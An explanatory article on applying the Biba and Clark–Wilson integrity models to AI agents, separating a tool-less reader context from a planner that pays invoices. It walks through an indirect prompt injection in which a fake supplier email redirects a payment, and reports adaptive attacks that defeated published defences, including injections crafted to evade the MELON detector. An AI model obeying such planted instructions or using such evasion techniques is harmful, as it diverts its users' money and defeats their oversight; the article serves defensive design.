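# Biba and Clark–Wilson integrity models in the design of AI agents that separate reading from acting

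## Why an agent that reads strangers' text should not also hold the tools

The Biba and Clark–Wilson models are sets of rules for protecting computer data against improper change. Kenneth Biba wrote the first in 1977 for military systems, and David Clark and David Wilson based the second on commercial bookkeeping in 1987. Both models matter again because companies now run AI agents that read messages from anyone and can also move money, so a stranger can sometimes control where the money goes by writing the right message.

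### Agents, tool calls and contexts

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot pay a bill on its own. An agent is a program that gives a model a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the inbox" or "make a transfer", and runs the ones the model selects. The model selects a tool by writing a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the values to run it with. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe the usual loop in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The program shows the model a system message (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request. The model reasons about the next step and writes a tool call, then the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. They repeat this until the task is complete. Many tool calls only fetch information. A call that changes something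 outside the agent, such as a payment or a sent message, is a consequential action.

A model's context is the text it processes to produce an output. In an ordinary agent, a single context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and as Hofer and colleagues explain, only special marker tokens tell the parts apart. The architecture processes an email the same way it processes a command. Developers train models to prioritize the user's words over a tool's output, and this works most of the time, but training can't guarantee it.

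Attackers can reach an agent through untrusted content, which is any text or data that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such content to make the agent act on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

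### What SQL injection had and prompt injection lacks

Security engineers have met a similar problem in SQL, the language of most databases. Suppose a web page asks for a supplier's name and pastes the answer into an SQL command. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command can end the name early, and the database will run the rest. Parameterised queries fixed this. The programmer sends the command with a gap where the name belongs, and the database parses it before the name is inserted. The structure of the command is then already settled, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

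In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that it is dangerous to hope for a similar fix for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no stage at which it parses the command before the data arrive. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a database can separate code from data because SQL has a formal grammar, whereas ordinary language has none and models learn to follow instructions wherever they occur. David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

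Parameterised queries stop an account number from acting as a command, but they do not check that the account belongs to the supplier.

### One invoice, one attack

A hypothetical firm buys its paper from Northgate Paper. It ordered 300 boxes at €14 each, and Northgate has delivered them all and now bills €4,200. The firm's records hold the order, the delivery note and the bank account to which it has always paid Northgate. An agent handles supplier email and pays invoices. It works in a single context, with tools to read the inbox, look up records, make payments and send messages. The accounts clerk tells it to pay the supplier invoices that came in this week.

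The inbox contains a genuine invoice from Northgate and an email from an attacker whose address resembles Northgate's. The attacker writes that Northgate has changed banks and gives a new account number. The attacker also claims that company policy requires automated systems to pay all open Northgate invoices to the new account first, without further confirmation.

The agent calls the inbox tool, and both emails enter the context below the clerk's request. It looks up the order and finds 300 boxes at €14, delivered in full, which matches the bill because the attacker didn't change the amount. When the model writes the payment call, its context contains two account numbers for Northgate, one from the firm's records and one from the email, which also gives a reason to use the new account. If the attack works, the model writes a call for €4,200 to that account, and the program runs it. The bank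 receives a well-formed order with the firm's valid credentials, and the agent tells the clerk that it has paid Northgate.

The attacker's email gives an order and supplies a false fact. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two resulting failures in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. An agent that obeys the order breaks "instruction integrity", the requirement that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent that only accepts the new account number, and copies it into a payment the clerk really did request, breaks "data flow integrity", the requirement that values in tool calls come from permitted sources. The distinction matters for defence because if the attacker deletes the sentence about company policy and leaves only the notice of a new bank, the email contains no order for a filter to detect, but it may still redirect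 the money and might fool a human clerk too.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

In computer security, integrity means nobody changes data or causes actions improperly, so the diverted €4,200 is a failure of integrity. Confidentiality means nobody learns what they should not, and it would have failed if the email had instead persuaded the agent to send Northgate's prices to a competitor. The two overlap in agents because data often leaks through a message that an attacker caused the agent to send, and a rule against improper tool calls would stop that message as well.

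Claims about a defence mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Here the attacker writes some of the content that the agent reads, knows how the system works, including its defences, and can try again after a failure. The attacker does not control the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the glue code, the ordinary deterministic code that passes data between contexts and checks every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues use essentially this threat model and describe it as standard. Assuming that the attacker knows the design is an old convention in cryptography, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone discloses the design.

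The model assumes that the user's request can be trusted, but a clerk might paste a stranger's text into it. It also assumes that tools work as documented, but Qu and colleagues point to a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent framework. A payment tool with hidden code could divert Northgate's money without any email, and no rule about who reads what would prevent it.

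### Measuring the danger

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks and pairs each one with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 security cases. Banking, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 cases. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. This combination closely resembles the Northgate attack. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to see what happened. The benchmark doesn't use a model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

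AgentDojo has two main measures. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Completion rate, which the paper calls utility, is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes correctly, and it is measured both with and without an attack. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. In 2024 the models completed less than 66% of tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker models also failed at the attacker's task.

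The success of an attack also seems to depend on the kind of work the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo with no defence. Attacks succeeded in 0% of the office cases, 19% of the banking cases and 58% of the Slack cases. In one office case they examined, the model read an injected instruction in a calendar entry and kept answering the user's question. Banking and Slack tasks already require the agent to act, so it could carry out the injected action along with the requested ones. The percentages deserve little weight because they come from one weak model on eight tasks per environment, but an agent that pays invoices does the same kind of work as the banking cases.

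AgentDojo's designers warned that stopping a fixed set of attacks proves little, because a defence can be tailored to those attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The Attacker Moves Second* by testing twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, with attacks adapted to each one. Some attacks came from programs that propose an injection, observe the result and refine it, and others from a competition with over 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the adapted ones. PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, did better than most but still let through 71%.

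MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same tool results, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. When Nasr and colleagues gave their attack program full knowledge of this design, it soon produced injections with an extra line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the rest, and the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95%. The filters failed because many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, such as a new policy under which rescheduling a meeting means deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

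Some of this overstates what a fraudster could do. The researchers allowed themselves large computing budgets, and when they attacked filters, they could see the filter's confidence score after each try. Two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks, where the user attacks the model. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and they collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

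Models have improved a great deal since. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, and the security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark built from such contests, now with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports that in September 2026, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts, compared with 15-attempt rates of 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published later that month. VentureBeat reported that in February an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

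These numbers are good enough that they would justify considerable trust in low-stakes work, but they do not measure how well Fable 5.1 resists an attacker who adapts to it. Contestants aimed their attacks at other models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target, since targeted ones usually score worse. The figures also depend on the version of the benchmark. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder gave its 15-attempt rate as 2.0%. By September, after the benchmark had gained new scenarios and 670 new attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%, though a change in testing conditions may account for part of the rise.

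An attacker can also profit from a low success rate by emailing many firms. If one email in a thousand succeeds, sending it to a thousand firms with invoices like Northgate's diverts one €4,200 payment on average, at almost no expense.

### Splitting the agent

Even if nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the email, the designer can ensure that following them achieves nothing. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger cannot make payments from the firm's account, so a model with a stranger's email in its context should not be able to either.

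If the rule were applied to a single-context agent, the firm would never pay an invoice. The proposed design therefore uses two contexts. The reader processes the untrusted content and has no tools. The planner chooses the tool calls and should receive only trusted content. Glue code passes data between them and checks each call. The contexts are separate when neither contains the other's text, even if the same model runs both. In the Northgate case, even if the attacker's email took over the reader completely, the reader could not pay anyone.

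*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) directly connects separating reading from acting to Biba's integrity levels, which bar a trusted party from reading less trusted data. An agent that falls to an injection has done what Biba's rule forbids. Clark and Wilson's rules may also suit agents because they come from bookkeeping, where outside paperwork has to enter the accounts and no single person should be able to approve a payment alone. Both models place their restrictions outside the component that might go wrong, and neither depends on recognising a malicious message, unlike most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

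It is less certain whether the old rules fit. Paying Northgate is a data-dependent task, meaning that untrusted content must determine which action the agent takes or what values it uses. The firm's records contain the order and the usual account, but the firm learns by email that Northgate has billed it and for how much. Seip and colleagues observe that strict isolation makes such tasks impossible by construction. Some values must pass from the reader to the planner before Northgate can be paid, and the attacker may have written them.

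## Biba's integrity levels: who may read from whom

Biba was working on a secure version of Multics, a multi-user operating system, for the US Air Force. Military computer security at the time dealt mostly with secrets. Its rules kept people without clearance from reading a classified file, and kept a program that had read one from copying it somewhere less protected. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Biba argued that such rules cannot protect a database of transport routes, which many ordinary programs need to read but hardly anyone should be able to change, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives the example of a heart monitor, whose users need its calibration data but should not be able to alter it.

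Biba gave every program and file an integrity level separate from its secrecy level. Secrecy rules let information flow only toward more secret places. Biba's preferred policy reverses the direction, letting information flow only from more trusted places to less trusted ones.

### Subjects, objects and levels

A subject is anything that actively handles information, such as a running program, and an object is a passive store, such as a file. A function i gives each of them an integrity level, and ≤ means "at or below". An object's level depends on how much damage an improper change to it could do. A subject's level depends on how trustworthy its user is, and Biba recommended keeping it as low as the subject's task permits. Some levels are not comparable, because Biba combined each rank with a set of fields such as logistics or budget control, and a budget program should not change logistics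 data, whatever its rank.

The Northgate example needs only two levels. The clerk's request, the firm's records and the payment system are high, and the inbox is low. These labels mix quality with importance, which Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* keep separate. The inbox is low because its contents are of doubtful quality, and the payment system is high because it is important.

Biba's rules govern three kinds of access:

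- A subject observes an object when the information there can make a difference to the state the subject ends up in. Running a program counts as observing the file that holds its instructions.
- A subject modifies an object when it changes what a later observation would find.
- A subject invokes another subject when it asks for a service. Since the request alters what the other subject does next, Biba treated invocation as a special case of modification.

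In an agent, the natural subject is the context rather than the model, because one model can serve as both planner and reader, just as two users can run the same program at different levels. Biba's definition of observing fits a language model closely. An email in the context changes the probabilities of the words that follow, even when the model doesn't obey it, so the context has observed the email. Looking up an order is also an observation, while making a payment is a modification, because it changes the firm's accounts.

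### Three policies

Biba's three main policies have two rules in common:

- s may modify o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).
- s₁ may invoke s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁).

No subject can therefore change anything above its own level, or give it orders. The policies differ in what happens when a subject reads.

| Policy | Rule for observing | Corresponding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | s may observe o only if i(s) ≤ i(o) | A planner that never reads email |
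| Low-water mark | s may observe any o, but i(s) then becomes min(i(s), i(o)) | One context that loses its payment tool after reading email |
| Ring | s may observe any o, and i(s) stays the same | An ordinary agent with instructions to be careful |

Suppose the attacker's notice of a new bank account is in the inbox. Under strict integrity, opening the inbox requires a low context and paying requires a high one, so no context can do both. Under the low-water mark, the agent starts high and looks up the order for 300 boxes, but opening the inbox drops it to low, and it can no longer pay anyone. Under the ring policy, the agent reads the notice, stays high, and may send €4,200 to the attacker.

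Biba recommended strict integrity for the Air Force system because it gave the strongest practicable protection and was simple enough to certify. It also blocks reads of lower-integrity objects, so a subject keeps its level and can continue with other work. Biba acknowledged the disadvantage that subjects can't read many objects they might need.

### Why information cannot rise

Biba defined a transfer path as a chain of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and subjects s₁, …, sₙ in which each subject sₖ observes oₖ and then modifies oₖ₊₁. Strict integrity guarantees that i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁), so information never ends at a higher integrity level than it started.

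To prove it, take any step k. The subject sₖ observed oₖ, so the observing rule gives i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ). It also modified oₖ₊₁, so the modifying rule gives i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ). Together these give:

i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ)

So each object in the chain is at or below the one before it. Because ≤ is transitive, the last object is at or below the first.

The proof also works for the low-water mark policy if i(sₖ) stands for the subject's level when it writes, since that level is at most i(oₖ) once the subject has read oₖ. It fails for the ring policy, where a single high subject can read a low object and write to a high one.

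The attacker therefore gains nothing by having a message relayed. If the reader summarises the email in a file, the planner can't open it, because the reader is low and can only write to low files, which the planner may not read. Adding more intermediate summaries doesn't change this. Clever wording doesn't help either, because the proof holds however a subject interprets what it reads. The proof does require correct labels, though. If an employee copies the notice of the new account into the supplier records, the notice becomes high and the planner may act on it.

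Northgate's genuine invoice cannot move up to a higher integrity level either. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, points out that a useful agent violates the classical requirement by design, because it pays the amount an invoice states. Dongol proposes a weaker standard, relative integrity, which compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same fixed plan and reads untrusted content as data, but never obeys instructions in it. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can make it do only what the reference agent could also do with the same trusted inputs and some choice of untrusted content.

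An invoice violates relative integrity if it causes the agent to make a second payment, because the reference agent pays once whatever the invoice contains. Adding the line "change the payee to Mallory" to an invoice does not violate relative integrity, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if that name were in the payee field. Relative integrity therefore allows the agent to use honest invoices. But if the plan takes the account number from the email, relative integrity also allows the diversion of Northgate's €4,200, which Biba's strict rules would stop.

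### A context that loses its tools

Narisetty and colleagues apply the low-water mark directly to agents. In their design, an agent whose integrity level has dropped can take a consequential action only if a trusted channel endorses it.

Dongol modelled small agents of this kind and proved their properties in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An agent has relative integrity, whichever injected instructions the model follows, if it loses every tool that an injection could call at or before its first untrusted read, and no later trusted input returns those tools. One of the agents locked its tools too late, after reading an email and then a secret, which left time for an injection to send the secret out. Dongol also modelled a banking task from AgentDojo in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. Revoking the payment tool at the first untrusted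 read stops the attack but also stops the agent from paying the bill.

Biba had already criticised this behaviour because a subject that reads the wrong thing can inadvertently lose access to objects it needs, with "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject". An invoice agent would lose access this way every morning.

Later researchers named the problem self-revocation. Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes a Linux module that makes such programs fail earlier. If lowering a program's integrity level would take away access it already has, the module refuses to open the less trusted file, instead of allowing the read and blocking a later write. Most programs can handle a file that won't open, but few can cope with losing permission to write to a file they have already opened. An agent with this rule could not open the inbox mid-payment, but it would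 at least find out before the job was half finished.

Reinitialising an agent means opening a fresh context, and the old text must be discarded along with the old integrity level. Dongol compared two agents that work in a loop. One got its tools back at the start of each round but kept the earlier emails in its context, so an injection from the previous round could make the agent use the tools as soon as they returned. The other began each round with a fresh session and had relative integrity.

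Starting a fresh context removes the invoice as well as the attack. A note carried over from the old context, such as "Northgate, €4,200", has low integrity, and reading it lowers the new context too. Restarting is therefore useful only when the next job doesn't depend on what the agent has just read. The clerk could also change the order of work, so that the agent pays any bills already in the firm's records before it opens the inbox.

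### Trusting the subject, or only keeping a record

The ring policy describes the single-context agent that the attacker fooled. Because no outside control prevents a corrupting observation under this policy, Biba made clear that the subject has to validate what it reads and that someone has to verify that it does so properly. In 1977, this verification meant proving things about a program's text, which was difficult but conceivable. Nobody can prove from a language model's weights that it will ignore a false notice about a bank account.

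Dongol reaches the same conclusion about spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. An agent with spotlighting lacks relative integrity because a proof must allow for a model that obeys the text anyway. This result describes the worst case, not how often it happens, and recent models resist most known injections. Biba accepted the ring policy as a fallback where strict integrity was too cumbersome, but warned that it offers no explicit protection against indirect sabotage, such as planted data.

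Biba also described an audit policy that records possible corruption but blocks nothing. Each subject s and object o has a corruption level, c(s) or c(o). When s observes o, c(s) becomes min(c(s), c(o)), and when s modifies o, c(o) becomes that same minimum. An object's corruption level is then the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it. In the Northgate case, the diverted payment would go through, and its entry in the accounts would carry the inbox's low level. Biba thought such an audit might help in a generally benign environment but was useless for prevention, because it gives a warning only after the damage has happened.

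Taint tracking in current agents refines this idea. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as any tool whose output may contain attacker-controlled content, and counts new data as tainted if tainted content causally contributed to it. The contribution is explicit if the attacker's account number appears in a payment, and implicit if the attacker's email causes the agent to make a payment that contains none of the email's text. Biba's rule requires no judgement about causes, because it treats everything a subject writes after reading low-integrity data as tainted.

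According to *AgentKernel* (2026), giving a whole session the label of its least trusted input misses no contamination but is unusable, since one excerpt from an untrusted web page makes most of the agent's memory inaccessible. AgentKernel instead labels each remembered item separately. Its designers accept that an attacker who obscures an item's source may get it a better label than it deserves. The memory system in *ClawMMU* (2026) stays closer to Biba and gives a derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs.

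A taint label protects the firm only if code checks it before a payment goes out. That check enforces a policy, so the designer still has to decide what an agent may do once its context contains a stranger's email.

### What LOMAC and Windows showed

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a Linux kernel add-on that tried the low-water mark on ordinary computers, using two integrity levels. System programs and configuration files were high, and the network and most users' files were low. A high process that read from the network or a low file dropped to low permanently, and could then not change a high file even with administrator rights. LOMAC could not distinguish a hijacked program from one that had read hostile data and was still working properly, so it demoted both. The case for separating an agent's reading from its acting starts from the same problem, because we cannot tell whether a model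 that has read hostile data is still working properly.

LOMAC did not work well with programs whose job is to act on outside data. One, pump, fetches network settings from a remote server and writes them into the machine's configuration files. Another, the system logger, copies messages from low programs into a high log. Fraser put both on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demotes. The list also included the remote login program, which administrators needed, and a small tool for copying downloaded files to the high level once an administrator had checked them. LOMAC would not contain an attacker who took over one of these programs while it was running at the high level. An agent that pays invoices is more like pump than a web browser, because its purpose is to change trusted records based on a message from outside.

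For most other work the policy was tolerable. Compiling the Linux kernel took 3.1% longer, although some narrower benchmarks slowed by as much as 16%. Editors and compilers that depend on temporary files could not run at the high level, since LOMAC treated all temporary files as low. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it, and the scientist, a very experienced user, did not notice for 11 days. That is weak evidence, because the scientist used the machine lightly during that time and nobody had done a formal usability study. An earlier version with three levels was more intrusive because users had to run separate text editors for files at different levels and remember which one to use. FreeBSD, a relative of Linux, still includes the policy, and its *mac_lomac.4* manual page recommends it for protecting both the operating system and valuable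 user data.

Windows has had integrity levels since Vista. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four (low, medium, high and system), and a low program cannot write to a medium file even if the file's access list permits it. The default policy in Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* blocks writing upward, and none of the other policies there blocks reading downward. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that Windows also stops a lower process from opening a higher one to read it, which is the opposite of Biba's restriction on reading. These rules are close to the ring policy. Internet Explorer ran at low, so an attacker who took it over could read most files but could not alter them.

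Anderson notes that Vista's developers dropped the ban on reading down, and concludes that Biba's model works poorly in practice unless it has many exceptions.

Windows does retain a limited form of the low-water mark. A new process gets the lower of its parent's level and its program file's level, so a low program file launched from a medium command line runs at low. A process's level can therefore be lowered by the code it starts from, but not by untrusted data it reads later. This makes sense for conventional software, where code and data are mostly distinct, but it gives little guidance for a language model, because any email it reads may act as both.

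### When the planner calls the reader

Under strict integrity, a high-integrity planner may invoke a low-integrity reader, but the reader may not return an answer. As Biba observed, a call that returns a reply consists of two invocations, one in each direction, so each subject needs permission to invoke the other. For a planner p and a reader r, this requires both i(r) ≤ i(p) and i(p) ≤ i(r), so they must be at the same level.

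Biba went further and required that, in general, the invoking subject should not even learn whether the operation succeeded. Seip and colleagues argue that even a single bit can be enough to steer a planner into a branch that suits the attacker. If the planner asks the reader whether Northgate has changed banks, and its plan includes updating the supplier's details if the answer is yes, the attacker only has to make the reader answer yes.

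*PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting an agent's stored memory, comes close to Biba's requirement. A reader searches the untrusted part of the memory, and the agent receives a handle that refers to a result without revealing it. The handle is the same whether the reader found nothing useful or failed while looking, so an attacker cannot use failures to send a signal.

A handle keeps the planner at a high integrity level, but the glue code that pays Northgate must replace the handle with €4,200. It then observes a low value and modifies a high object, which the theorem rules out. The designer can exempt the glue code, as Fraser exempted pump. Anderson's objection then applies, because Biba's model provides no effective way to protect or confine exempt programs. The model also doesn't specify what the code should check before raising a value to a higher level, a step that security researchers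 call endorsement and that Clark and Wilson included in their rules.

### Errors that no attacker planted

Suppose instead that the planner reads nothing from outside the firm, only the clerk's request and the firm's records. It then writes a payment to Northgate for €42,000 rather than the correct €4,200, or pays the correct amount twice. The planner has still obeyed all of Biba's rules, because it is a high-integrity subject that read and modified only high-integrity objects.

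Secrecy and integrity are not fully symmetric. According to the Purdue University slides, a program must read a secret to leak it, but it can introduce bad data without reading any. Restrictions on reading and writing can therefore keep a secret even from an untrusted program, whereas integrity always requires some trust in the subject. The strict policy and the low-water mark both assume that a subject with sound inputs produces sound output, but language models sometimes make mistakes even when their inputs are good.

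Biba conceded in the MITRE report that integrity levels have little effect on accidental errors. He noted in a footnote that an error in a privileged program will sometimes, by chance, produce an improper change. His remedy was finer control, specific to each application and supported by program verification.

Dongol's relative integrity has a similar gap. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory, regardless of what the invoice contains, does not violate it, because the attacker's content made no difference to what the agent did. Relative integrity does exclude errors that vary from run to run, such as those from a model's random choices, if the reference agent could never make them.

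The firm cannot verify the planner the way Biba hoped to verify programs, but it can check the planner's payments against its own books. It can confirm that 300 boxes at €14 come to €4,200 and see whether it has already paid Northgate for them. Integrity levels cannot express either check, because they depend on a record's source, not its contents.

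## Clark and Wilson's rules: certified procedures and divided duties

Clark and Wilson's model is built around checks on the content of a change, which Biba's integrity levels cannot express. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney observed that businesses had protected their accounts from fraud and error long before they had computers. Businesses restricted how staff could change the books and required several people to take part. Clark and Wilson called these practices the well-formed transaction and separation of duty, and turned them into nine rules for a computer system.

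### Buying paper

A well-formed transaction changes data only in ways that keep it consistent. The standard example is double-entry bookkeeping. When the firm pays Northgate €4,200, the bookkeeper subtracts that sum from both the cash account and the amount the firm owes Northgate. If the bookkeeper makes only one of these entries, the books don't balance, which reveals the mistake. A computer version of the transaction makes both entries or neither.

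Clark and Wilson illustrate the division of duties with a purchase, which they split into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising the payment. The payment should wait until the other three steps are complete. An employee who could take all four steps could order 300 boxes from an invented supplier, record a delivery that never happened and pay the bill. The books would balance despite the false entries. If a different person takes each step, the fraud needs a conspiracy, because whoever records deliveries will look for the boxes.

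The diverted Northgate payment would pass all four steps, since the order, delivery and invoice are genuine and the attacker has changed only the account number. The firm therefore has to make maintaining suppliers' bank details a further duty and give it to someone who doesn't make payments. The single-context agent reads the notice of the new account, decides whether to accept it and makes the payment, all in the same context.

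### The nine rules

The rules use four terms. A constrained data item (CDI), such as the supplier's bank record, the orders or the ledger, is data that only certified procedures may change. An unconstrained data item (UDI), such as the attacker's email, has no integrity guarantee. A transformation procedure (TP), such as the payment routine, is a program that someone has certified to take CDIs from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure (IVP) checks that the CDIs are valid at a given moment, as an accountant does when balancing the books.

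Five of the rules say what people must certify:

- C1: Every IVP properly establishes that all CDIs are valid at the time it runs.
- C2: Every TP takes valid CDIs to a valid final state. The certifier lists the sets of CDIs for which this holds.
- C3: The list of who may run which TP respects separation of duty.
- C4: Every TP writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.
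- C5: A TP that takes a UDI as input performs a valid transformation or none at all, for every possible value of the UDI. It either turns the UDI into a CDI or rejects it.

The other four say what the system must enforce:

- E1: Only TPs can change CDIs, and each TP can change only the CDIs that its certifier listed.
- E2: The system keeps a list of triples of the form (user, TP, {CDIs}) and runs nothing that is not on it.
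- E3: The system authenticates every user who tries to run a TP.
- E4: Only someone entitled to certify a procedure can change the lists that concern it, and that person cannot run the procedure.

### Why valid data should stay valid

Let V(s) mean that the CDIs in state s meet all of the firm's integrity conditions. An IVP confirms V(s₀) for the starting state. By E1, the CDIs change only when some TP runs, so each new state is sₖ₊₁ = Tₖ(sₖ, u), where u is whatever outside input the procedure takes. C2 and C5 require that, for every u:

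V(s) ⇒ V(T(s, u))

A rejected input leaves s unchanged, which also satisfies the condition. V holds for s₀, and if it holds for sₖ it holds for sₖ₊₁, so by induction it holds after any number of transactions. Unlike Biba's theorem, which was about where information came from, this one is about whether the data is correct, as the firm defines correctness in V.

*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) collects the reactions of 38 specialists who met in October 1987 to test the model. The working group on assurance, which included Clark himself, severely doubted the induction. One problem was the choice of V. If "valid" means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts as long as they keep them balanced. For example, the books would still balance after a payment of €4,200 to the attacker. To rule this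 out, the firm has to think beforehand to add a condition that the money went to the account in the supplier's record.

The group also complained that the model ignores synchronisation. If two runs of the payment routine start at the same moment, both could find Northgate's invoice unpaid and pay it. Either run would have been valid alone, so certifying the routine by itself would not reveal the fault. An agent that retries a slow tool call could cause this, so the routine needs a lock that makes the second run wait for the first.

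An IVP might not catch such errors either. The group expected programmers to write each IVP to mirror the procedure it checks, and most specification errors are omissions, which the IVP would share. In their reply, Clark and Wilson said the induction needs very little from an IVP, because an empty system is trivially valid. They wanted IVPs because in practice nobody fully trusts the other controls, which is why even careful firms balance their books every year. A serious IVP has to compare the data with the outside world, for example by counting stock. For the invoice agent, this would mean comparing the ledger with the bank's statement and with Northgate's own record of what it has received.

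### What people certify and what the system enforces

The certification (C) rules require human judgement about a particular business. Someone has to decide what "valid" means for this firm's accounts, then read the payment routine and judge whether it keeps them valid. The enforcement (E) rules are the same for every business, and the system applies them each time anyone runs a procedure. Certification is much harder than enforcement, so the model is designed to require as little of it as possible.

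After looking at the secure operating systems of the day, the assurance group declared enforcement of the E rules "a solved problem" and turned to the C rules. Separating the two sets of rules is also useful for agents, because a program can check whether a triple is on the list without knowing how a language model arrived at its tool call. The E rules therefore apply to a model as easily as to a clerk.

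A system can enforce some conditions that people would otherwise have to certify. In a paper for the workshop, William Murray described IBM's Advanced Administrative System, a sales and order system dating from 1966 that had tens of thousands of users. By Murray's account, it implemented all nine rules before Clark and Wilson wrote them. An early audit found many employees with combinations of permissions that no one should have held. The developers said this was a matter for the employees' managers, but the number of transaction types kept growing, and no manager could know all the dangerous pairs. IBM therefore built a "conflict matrix", in which the owner of each transaction listed the others that the same person must not have. At first the system only advised managers of a conflict. Later audits still found too many exceptions, so IBM made the system refuse conflicting permissions.

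Murray concluded that the computer has to enforce C3 in any complex system, because too few people know enough to do it by hand. A similar problem arises as agents accumulate tools. An agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs, and a developer who adds another tool is unlikely to consider what it permits in combination with each of the others.

The nine rules apply to the invoice agent as follows:

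| Rule | What the firm does | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Runs a nightly job that compares the ledger with orders, deliveries and the bank's statement | A diverted payment goes unnoticed until Northgate complains |
| C2 | Reviews and tests the payment routine against the records it uses | The routine pays the same invoice twice |
| C3 | Checks that nobody can both change a supplier's bank account and pay that supplier | One hijacked context does both |
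| C4 | Has the routine log each request, invoice, account and result | Nobody can trace which email led to a payment |
| C5 | Certifies an intake routine that accepts a matching invoice or rejects it | Text from an email enters the records unchecked |
| E1 | Gives only the certified routines write access to the ledger and the bank record | The planner edits the bank record directly |
| E2 | Lists the planner for "pay invoice" but not for "change bank account" | The planner runs any routine that an email suggests |
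| E3 | Confirms that a request comes from the clerk's login session | An email that claims to be from the clerk starts a payment |
| E4 | Lets only the finance controller edit the list, and bars the controller from paying invoices | A hijacked agent grants itself new permissions |

The E2 list would include these triples:

- (planner, pay invoice, {orders, delivery notes, supplier bank record, ledger, log})
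- (supplier manager, change bank account, {supplier bank record, log})

The reader appears in no triple. The planner should have its own entry, because if it ran under the clerk's login it would inherit every permission the clerk holds, including those for work that nobody delegated to it. If the attacker's email caused the planner to try to change Northgate's bank details, the system would find no matching triple and refuse. E4 also prevents the planner from adding the missing triple, since the planner has no tool that edits the list and no instruction in an email can supply one.

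### Can a language model be a transformation procedure?

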